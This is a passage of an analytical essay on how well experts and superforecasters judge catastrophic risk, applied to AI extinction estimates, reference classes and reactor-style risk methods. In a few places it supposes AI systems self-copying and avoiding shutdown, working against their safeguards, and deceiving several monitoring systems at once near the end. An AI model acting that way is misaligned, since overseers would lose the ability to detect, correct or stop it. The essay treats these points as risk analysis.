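Only four of the 13 participants in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 were nuclear specialists. Despite these small samples, the contrast between the two subjects suggests that specialist knowledge helps with some long-range questions but not others.

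### Experts and lay people on risk

Forecasting politics is quite different from judging the risks of a reactor. Psychologists have compared experts and the public more directly on physical risks, but they have seldom checked who was right. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine such studies and found little evidence that experts judged risks differently from the public or more accurately. In most of the studies experts saw less danger, but the experts and the public also differed in social background, which is linked to how people see risk.

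Only one of the nine studies checked judgments against death rates. In that 1985 study, researchers asked 15 experts and three lay groups to rate the "risk" of 30 hazards. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with annual deaths, compared with 0.50 to 0.62 for the lay groups. Wright and colleagues doubt that this is strong evidence that experts judge risk better. Lay people may have taken "risk" to include whether a hazard was voluntary or controllable. The experts also probably lacked specialist knowledge of some of the hazards, which ranged from mountain climbing to nuclear power.

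In a later and better test, the same three psychologists compared students with life insurance underwriters, who assess the risk of death for a living (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002, *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments*). The underwriters did slightly better on several measures, but both groups overestimated how likely people were to die of particular conditions. Underwriters get little useful feedback, since a customer they should have refused may not die until 20 years into the policy. Firms judge trainees by how closely they agree with their seniors, so underwriters can agree with one another without being accurate.

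Two tests of accuracy are too few to show that experts are no better than the public. Wright and colleagues nevertheless expect experts to judge rare hazards about as poorly as lay people do, because nobody gets feedback on such hazards. The atmospheric ignition case suggests this is too pessimistic. Bethe had no experience of atmospheric ignition, but he had years of experience with nuclear reactions, and whether the atmosphere could ignite depended on those. Bernard Davis likewise had no record of escaped recombinant bacteria to draw on, but he knew how bacteria compete. Expertise on a related problem can carry over if the new hazard depends on that problem. By contrast, GE's engineers knew how often single relays failed, but the risk depended on how often relays failed together.

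### How far this transfers to hazards without a record

The IARPA tournament left out questions about very unlikely events, which matter most here. Moore and colleagues report that the organisers dropped events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance as too easy. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record on the remaining questions without being able to tell a risk of one in 1,000 from one in a million. The questions were also short-term, staying open for 114 days on average.

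The long-range study has a similar gap. Forecasters could choose only multiples of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

Averaging may transfer better. In the long-range study, the average of many forecasts was more accurate than most individual forecasters, and averaging helped most on 25-year forecasts. But averaging works because forecasters make different mistakes, so it could not have removed the optimism that early outside studies of the Shuttle adopted from NASA's own experts.

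A rare catastrophe can also reverse a ranking based on years without one. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if one had broken out by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

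They recommend a logarithmic score for such events, which is −ln(f) when an event with forecast probability f happens. For the single Challenger flight, the Brier score would have been 1.00 for the managers' estimate of one in 100,000 and 0.98 for the engineers' one in 100, which is nearly a tie. The logarithmic scores would have been 11.5 and 4.6, where lower is better.

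## Estimates of AI risk by experts and generalist forecasters, and their accuracy so far

No accident has yet tested anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will kill a large part of humanity. But many people who made such estimates also forecast how fast AI would improve, and a good number of those forecasts had resolved by late 2026.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters. The rest were experts in fields relevant to threats to humanity, such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, and each team summarized its members' main arguments.

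Forecasting contests usually reward accuracy, but forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes. For dates after 2030, the Institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each person gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and those who predicted the others best got the highest scores. The Institute also gave prizes for good written explanations.

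These were the median estimates for AI. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humans died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
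| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and their estimate for 2030 is 200 times as high. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger gives 6% and 1% for AI, but those are the tournament's figures for extinction from any cause. The two groups disagreed less about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the various threats.

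There are reasons to doubt both sets of numbers. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

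Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' forecasts, seemed to favour the superforecasters over the experts. In both groups, the best predictors gave lower risks. The top fifth of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for the AI experts as a whole, though that top fifth was only five people. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another, and they were no better than the experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members talk to each other a lot, so predicting one another's views is a poor test of how well they can forecast AI.

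The wording of the question may matter even more. When the Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in ...") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A member of the Institute's staff, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts had already thought about the subject. That is plausible, but the two groups' estimates of extinction risk by 2100 differed only by a factor of eight. Even if the effect were 100,000 times smaller than it was for the public, it would still change estimates by a factor of about ten.

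### Four months of argument

The organisers hoped that the groups would learn from each other. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, although participants could earn money by persuading people.

Some participants blamed the format, in which they argued through written comments. One recalled that most teammates were anonymous usernames and that feedback often took more than a week. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn.

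The Institute's later study of 22 people is better evidence on this point. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe and the skeptical group 0.12%. According to Karger, participants spent 50 to 100 hours on the question and largely understood each other's arguments by the end, yet they converged very little. They also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might change their minds. The two groups began about 25 percentage points apart and expected the answer to the best single question to narrow the gap by about one point.

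One of these questions was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The skeptics said a yes would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But they thought the chance of a yes was only about 1%, so they did not expect to learn much from the answer.

### Forecasts that events have settled

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. For the four below, the Forecasting Research Institute reported the probability each group had given to the AI progress that occurred.

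| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

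The experts and the superforecasters both gave each of these outcomes less than a 50% chance, but the superforecasters were further off every time. The results would favour the experts by about 65 to one if the four questions were independent, but rapid progress in language models drove all four outcomes. If that progress counts as a single surprise, the ratio falls to between two and four to one.

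Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a contest in which paid forecasters predicted AI benchmark scores. They expected the best score on the MATH benchmark in mid-2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%.

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, so their better result on AI may come partly from this general tendency rather than from knowing more about AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

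Todd (October 2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored more recent forecasts against the previous 18 months of AI progress and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were generally the only ones who were too optimistic, and only slightly. Anyone who assumed that what these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

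| Quantity | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the evaluator METR's measure | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
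| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the first two were higher than most people's. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario written to show an especially fast takeoff, projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Overall, though, events moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

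AI researchers have forecast AI's progress in mathematics poorly. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences were surveyed on when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

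Todd's scoring has limits because Todd chose which forecasts to review, including Todd's own, and many of them depended on whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so forecasters who expected the most progress tended to score well whether or not they had good reasons, just as someone who always predicts no accident scores well until one happens. The forecasters who expected little effect on GDP or employment by late 2026 were right, so sceptical forecasts about AI were not all wrong.

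### Current warnings

The term "AI insiders" covers people in very different positions. Company leaders have a financial stake in their firms and speak for them. Company researchers know the systems firsthand, and their pay depends on the same firms. Academics may know the methods equally well but often have less access to the newest models.

In joint statements, AI leaders have acknowledged the danger without estimating its probability, so the statements can't be scored as forecasts. In 2023, for example, the heads of the top American laboratories were among hundreds who signed a statement asking governments and others to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war (AFP, *Doomsday tech*, 2026).

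Company researchers have been blunter. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports Coxon's claim that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity this decade. Others at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind then spoke out. Coxon also wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language in public and express more fear in private. If so, their public statements understate their fears, but outsiders have no good way to check what they say in private.

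One of that week's warnings did include a probability. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that a senior safety researcher at one of the largest AI companies put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Express News' *Experts are concerned that the risk of human extinction has increased* (2026) gives the figure as 10%. That is over 300 times the superforecasters' 2022 estimate for extinction by 2050, even though their estimate covers a period ending 14 years later.

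In July 2026 more than 1,100 people at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. People can sign such a letter for many reasons and with different estimates of AI risk.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, has become more alarmed. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". According to Forbes Australia, he told an audience in Toronto in November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The deadline makes this warning more specific than most, but "high" could mean 10% or 60%.

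Academics' views are harder to isolate because surveys of AI researchers usually cover university and company staff together. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This policy view doesn't show how large they think the risk is, since someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1% could favour a slowdown and someone who puts it at 10% could oppose one.

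Researchers' views about timing have also changed quickly. AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the think tank RAND, reports that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date by which machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human researchers directed and checked it. The review also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing and risk, so splitting insiders into three groups still hides a lot of disagreement.

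Waiting will do little to show which estimates of extinction risk are more accurate. Humanity's survival to 2036 would be only 1.11 times as likely if the risk of extinction by then were near zero as if it were 10%.

### From capability to catastrophe

It is tempting to reason that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, so they have probably underestimated AI risk too. This is partly right. Suppose that a catastrophe requires very advanced AI, and let A be the arrival of such AI and C the catastrophe. Then

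P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A)

Forecasts of AI benchmarks and revenue mostly test how well people judge the chance that powerful AI will be built, and barely test how well they judge the chance of catastrophe once it exists.

After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to estimate the risk of extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, arrived by 2070. Among respondents, the superforecasters' median estimate rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So if the superforecasters accepted that they were entirely wrong about timing, their estimate would roughly quadruple, but it would still be a sixth of the experts' estimate under the same assumption.

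In the 22-person study, the skeptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave an 88% chance. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by these figures gives a P(C | A) of about 0.13% for the skeptics and 23% for the concerned group. Almost all of their disagreement was about what would happen after powerful AI arrived.

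Benchmarks such as FrontierMath don't measure what the risk from AI depends on, so even a perfect forecast of their scores would not have helped settle the tournament teams' disagreements. The teams argued about whether AI systems would have any reason to harm people, whether people would hand them control of critical systems, and whether safety research would keep up. Skeptics added that killing everyone would be very hard because millions of people live in remote places. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once.

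The public badly underestimated recent AI progress. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, described by SmarterArticles, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Superforecasters made much the same error about progress but held nearly opposite views about extinction. This fits the tournament results, in which short-range accuracy was not linked to views on long-run risk. The people most and least worried about AI also agreed on many of the short-range questions, so the outcomes of those questions favour neither side.

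The evidence is weak but has some value. Superforecasters expected only about 8% of this century's AI extinction risk to fall before 2050, while the AI experts expected 37%. Anyone who now expects advanced AI decades earlier than they did in October 2022, when the tournament closed, should move some of the later risk to earlier years. Faster progress also leaves less time for safety research, though some teams argued that AI systems might help with it. So the superforecasters' figures for 2030 and 2050 are probably more out of date than their figure for 2100.

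Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Four years later, Sarma and colleagues still found that too few forecasts had resolved to judge anyone's calibration on advanced AI. They recommended that forecasting institutions be independent of the companies whose futures they predict.

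AI may soon do much of this forecasting. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and researchers are trying to find out how quickly this success fades on less ordinary ones. Questions about human extinction are among the least ordinary, and AI forecasters have no more past cases to learn from than people do.

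## Whether the earlier cases are a fair reference class for AI

A forecaster who has no record for a new hazard can use the record of a reference class, meaning a set of similar hazards. Insurers do this when they set a new driver's premium from the accidents of other drivers in the same city. The forecaster starts from how often the event has happened in the reference class and then adjusts for what is unusual about the new case. According to *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), Tetlock's research suggests that the best forecasters typically work in this order.

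### How the choice of class changes the answer

Any new case belongs to many reference classes, and they can give very different rates. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. If only events that killed at least 10% count, the rate falls to 0.2% a year.

Freitas-Groff collected reference classes that might fit an AI more capable than people and used each to estimate the chance of human extinction over fifty years.

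| Reference class | Weighted average | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | 0.005% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.1% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 6.3% |
| The arrival of a much more intelligent species | 6.7% | 67% |

The averages differ by a factor of more than 1,000. Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff put the starting estimate for extinction by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six.

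Reactors and gene splicing belong among the inventions that seemed threatening. No invention has killed everyone, so Freitas-Groff had to assume a prior and update it on the clean record. With that prior, the estimate after n harmless inventions is

0.5 ÷ (n + 1)

Counting about 81 separate inventions gives 0.6%, while grouping them into about seven broad categories gives 6.3%. Both calculations use the same history, so the tenfold difference comes from how one counts it. Even with the longer list, a figure far below 1% would need further argument.

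Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep proposing a reference class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that people can at least see which classes a high or low estimate depends on.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no reference class is close enough to AI. They think we can learn nothing from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution or deadly accidents about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. If they are right, reference classes support neither very low estimates of the risk nor high ones.

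The choice of reference class also seems to lie behind the disagreement in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of 22 people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived, as when humans reached new continents and many of the large mammals there died out. The two groups disagreed mainly about timing. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm, a broader category than extinction. But the median skeptic expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045.

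### Six traits

AI can be compared with the earlier cases trait by trait.

| Trait | Atmospheric ignition and colliders | Reactors and the Shuttle | Recombinant DNA | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an accepted theory limit the harm? | Largely | It limits the size of an accident but not its probability | Partly | No |
| Has nature already run the experiment? | For colliders | No | Largely | Only in the evolution of humans |
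| Do small failures give warning? | No | Yes | Yes, in laboratory tests | Some do |
| Can the hazard act against its safeguards? | No | No | Microbes evolve but cannot plan | Possibly |
| Can people pause and contain the work? | Yes, at a few sites | Yes, one plant or vehicle at a time | Yes | With difficulty |
| Which way do insiders' interests point? | Towards reassurance | Mostly towards reassurance | Both ways | Both ways |

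The fear that a bomb would ignite the air faded because it had far too little energy to do so, and fears about colliders faded because cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years. Neither fact bears on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AI with asteroids, where astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. The main unknowns for AI are technical progress and how people will govern the technology, and nobody has a reliable model of either.

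The closest natural precedent for AI is the evolution of human intelligence, which went badly for many other species even without human hostility. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, gives the example of the sea mink, which people hunted to extinction without intending to wipe it out. Freitas-Groff cautions that AI may differ from any biological species, so this precedent is a weak guide. Still, AI has no reassuring natural precedent of the kind that existed for gene splicing and colliders.

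In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) discuss an argument from a 2019 conversation with the researcher Rohin Shah that AI systems will probably fail in ways that fall short of extinction first, and that people will learn from those failures. They reply that nobody knows how fast AI will advance or how it will fail. Reactor engineers did learn from Three Mile Island, which supports this argument. But NASA officials had seen damaged O-rings on several flights and took them as evidence of a safety margin, so small failures help only if people interpret them correctly.

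The largest difference is that an AI system might work against its safeguards, whereas a valve can only malfunction. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares modelling an AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Freitas-Groff points out that killing every last human by accident would be hard, and that a system pursuing a goal could make extinction more likely. Eden disagrees that AI is a special case, calling its risk "essentially like" that of any powerful technology, such as atomic energy or recombinant DNA. But Eden also reports that research has largely found it difficult, if not impossible, to control agents more intelligent than their makers, a problem that reactors did not pose.

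AI research would also be harder to pause and contain. Every scientist appears to have observed the 1974 moratorium on gene splicing, but Eden expects advanced AI research to continue in secret if it is banned, because armies and companies have so much to gain. Wisakanto and colleagues note that openly available models were only slightly behind closed ones, so a dangerous ability could spread before safeguards were ready. Even good containment may achieve little if the first escape is fatal. Grace imagines a laboratory that lets out a microbe about once a month and then halves the rate. This halves the harm if the microbe causes stomach aches, but only delays the disaster by about a month if the microbe ends civilisation.

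In her 2015 study, Grace compared Asilomar and AI trait by trait to find out whether preparing for AI was unrealistically ambitious. She found the cases alike in that the risks were fairly new, hard to reason about and hard to get safe feedback on. They differed in two main ways. Eminent biologists led the response to recombinant DNA, while AI researchers rarely led work on AI risk, and the biologists were dealing with immediate experiments rather than dangers 15 or more years away. Both differences have narrowed, since leading AI researchers now issue warnings and some expect a catastrophe within a few years. Asilomar, where Grace concluded that the feared hazards were almost non-existent, is therefore a closer match for AI than it was in 2015.

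### The argument from failed alarms

Skeptics can argue that people have often predicted catastrophe, that it has seldom come, and that a generalist who knows little about AI should start from that record. Bailey, in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, lists some failed predictions. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that famine would kill hundreds of millions in the 1970s, and in 1970 the head of the Smithsonian Institution expected 75% of animal species to be extinct before 2000. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* adds that the base rate for human extinction is zero, though it concedes that the past is a limited guide to the future.

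Bailey picked these predictions because they failed, so they cannot show how often alarms fail. Mazur's list of 31 controversies, compiled in advance, had 13 false alarms. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* also cites Tetlock for the claim that domain experts consistently overestimate risks from their own field. But Tetlock's long-range study found that specialists overestimated nuclear proliferation less than other forecasters did.

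*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives a better argument for trusting generalists. Participants in the 2022 tournament who were most worried about AI also gave higher probabilities to catastrophes that seem unrelated to it. This suggests that part of their worry comes from general pessimism, which a specialist might never have to correct, whereas superforecasters who are too optimistic see their forecasts fail and can adjust.

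Feedback on past forecasts works for ordinary events but hardly at all for rare ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If they answered different questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would get the better Brier score. If they answered the same questions, it would take roughly 100,000, but the 2022 tournament had only 38 questions with known answers. A superforecaster's record therefore cannot show whether the right figure for AI is 1% or one in a million.

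Narayanan and Kapoor think logarithmic scoring favours high estimates. It penalises a forecaster without limit for giving zero probability to something that happens, but only slightly for exaggerating a small risk, so someone who is unsure does best to choose the higher end of their range. This applies only to forecasters who expect to be scored, and no one would be alive to score a forecast of extinction that came true.

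### The argument against using the list

The strongest objection to using the earlier cases as a reference class for AI is that none of those hazards was a capable agent. If AI is dangerous because it is one, even a hundred harmless machines would be little evidence about its risk.

The list also cannot include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to add it, as with the colliders. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post written to answer people who say that doomsday prophets have always been wrong, notes that such a prediction can come true only once.

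Survivorship bias weakens the record but doesn't make it worthless. People would still be here to record a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, and no accident with a new technology has done that. If new technologies often came close to destroying the world, some of them should have caused disasters on that scale. This reasoning fails for a hazard that would either do nothing or kill everyone, as people feared vacuum decay would. Whether AI is like that depends on how suddenly it could get out of control, which is disputed.

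### How much safety someone has to show

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the argument over odds should start with how low they need to be. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He takes a standard from commercial aviation, where about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year make roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He offers that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that might threaten the human species.

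No reference class could show that AI meets a standard of 1 in 10 million, because by the rule of three that would take about 30 million harmless technologies. Even the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% in the 22-person study is 12,000 times that standard. Someone can therefore agree with the skeptics about the odds and with Price that the risk is far from acceptable. However, this comparison leaves out AI's benefits, and people accept some risk in order to fly.

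Price considers the objection that this principle would forbid almost anything, since someone can always imagine a disaster with a tiny probability. Price answers that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor regard those probabilities as guesses, and argue that a government should not limit people's freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject. Price would reply that rough expert judgments are all anyone has, and that doing nothing is also a choice. The underlying disagreement is about who has to make the case when nobody can produce a reliable probability. Price would ask those who dismiss the risk to do so, while Narayanan and Kapoor would ask those who want restrictions.

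### Warnings against interest

Many AI insiders who raise the alarm earn their living from AI, so their warnings seem to go against their own interest. Price uses the Challenger disaster to show why such people should be listened to. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Thiokol, warned managers in a memo six months before the accident that the seals could cause a catastrophe. The night before the launch, he and his colleagues argued against it for hours. One NASA manager asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers.

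Boisjoly was right, and so was Stephen Hanauer when he told his superiors at the AEC that GE's probabilities were fake. The biologists who halted their own experiments in 1974 also warned against their own interest, but they overestimated the danger. Such a warning is good evidence that the person believes it, though the person may still be wrong.

Some people who warn about AI may lose nothing by it. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* which argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "works to the advantage of tech firms", because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. Price calls the editorial's dismissal of the danger close to reckless, since the journal had no comparable body of expertise on the other side. Still, it is reasonable to suspect self-interest when a chief executive describes the firm's own product as potentially world-changing, but much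 less so with someone like Jacob Coxon, who gave up a job at Anthropic.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a better objection, which holds even if everyone is sincere. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues then reinforce this belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful will naturally think it could do great harm. On this account, many insiders would be alarmed even if the danger were small.

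Suppose widespread alarm among insiders has a probability of 80% if AI will cause a catastrophe and 40% if it will not. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so someone who observes such alarm should convert their starting probability of catastrophe into odds and double them.

| Starting probability | Starting odds | Odds after the alarm | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2% |
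| 10% | 1 to 9 | 2 to 9 | 18% |

Two people whose estimates began ten times apart are still nine times apart, so the result depends mostly on the starting estimate, and therefore on the choice of reference class. Moving the first person to 18% would require a ratio of 22, meaning that widespread alarm would have a probability below 5% if AI turned out safe. Asilomar is a reason to doubt that alarm would be so rare in that case. Further signatures on an open letter don't each double the odds again, because the signatories have mostly read the same arguments and talked to each other.

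### Reactor methods for AI

If accident rates cannot be estimated from past cases, analysts can try to calculate them by combining the probabilities of the individual failures that could lead to an accident, as Rasmussen's team did for nuclear reactors. Several groups have tried to adapt such methods to AI since 2023.

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed techniques from nuclear power, aviation, finance and biological laboratories. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should assess risks before releasing a model, and 94% that they should do so before training one. They left out techniques designed for hardware reliability. They doubted that fault trees and event trees could provide deep insight on their own, because an AI catastrophe would involve politics and economics as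 well as broken components. The techniques they strongly recommended include the Delphi method, which collects and combines experts' forecasts.

Wisakanto and colleagues kept more of the reactor approach. They explain that a modern AI system can't be divided into parts with known failure rates, the way a power grid can be divided into generators and breakers. Their method therefore traces the ways an AI system's abilities could lead to harm in society. Assessors must estimate the likelihood and severity of each in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and write down their assumptions.

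Governments have started to ask for AI risk modelling without settling how to do it. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the European Union's code of practice for AI companies requires "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define it, and California's law SB 53 also leaves the methods largely open. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies assess the risks before large training runs, much as nuclear operators must present a safety case before building a plant. Jackson and colleagues drew inspiration from the 1975 reactor study and compared two proposals for AI. One estimates the risk of particular scenarios, and the other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of how events depend on one another that analysts can update with new test results or incident reports. Jackson and colleagues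 found no consensus on best practice.

The reactor case gives some reason to attempt a risk assessment for AI. WASH-1400 produced a core-melt estimate far above what its sponsors expected, and it drew attention to small leaks and human error. An AI assessment could be just as useful for finding neglected dangers, even if nobody trusted its overall risk estimate.

A total risk estimate for AI would be much less reliable than Rasmussen's for reactors, and even his defenders thought his error bars were too narrow. His team could borrow failure rates for pumps and valves from other industries, but an AI team has to ask experts, who already disagree by large factors about the total risk. If their opinions go into the model as data, the model will mostly reproduce them while making them look more precise, as happened when NASA made outside analysts use its own experts' figures.

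Common-cause failure is also likely to be worse for AI than for reactors. An AI system that has learned to deceive one of a company's monitoring systems may deceive the others in the same way, so three monitors may be little better than one. Reactor engineers could look for shared power supplies, but here the shared cause would be the AI system itself, and the company might not know that the system had learned to deceive its monitors.

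Jackson and colleagues call for independent evaluation and for institutions that keep risk models up to date. Both would address weaknesses in the reactor study, WASH-1400. The AEC promoted the technology it was assessing, and the study took three years to analyse two plants. An AI company may replace its best model several times in that period.

Counting near misses, as the 1982 precursor study did for reactors, may be the method that applies best to AI, because it does not require dividing an AI system into parts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes researchers who want a reporting system for AI accidents and near misses like those in nuclear power and aviation. The reactor study was possible only because plant operators had filed reports for a decade, including many on events that harmed no one.
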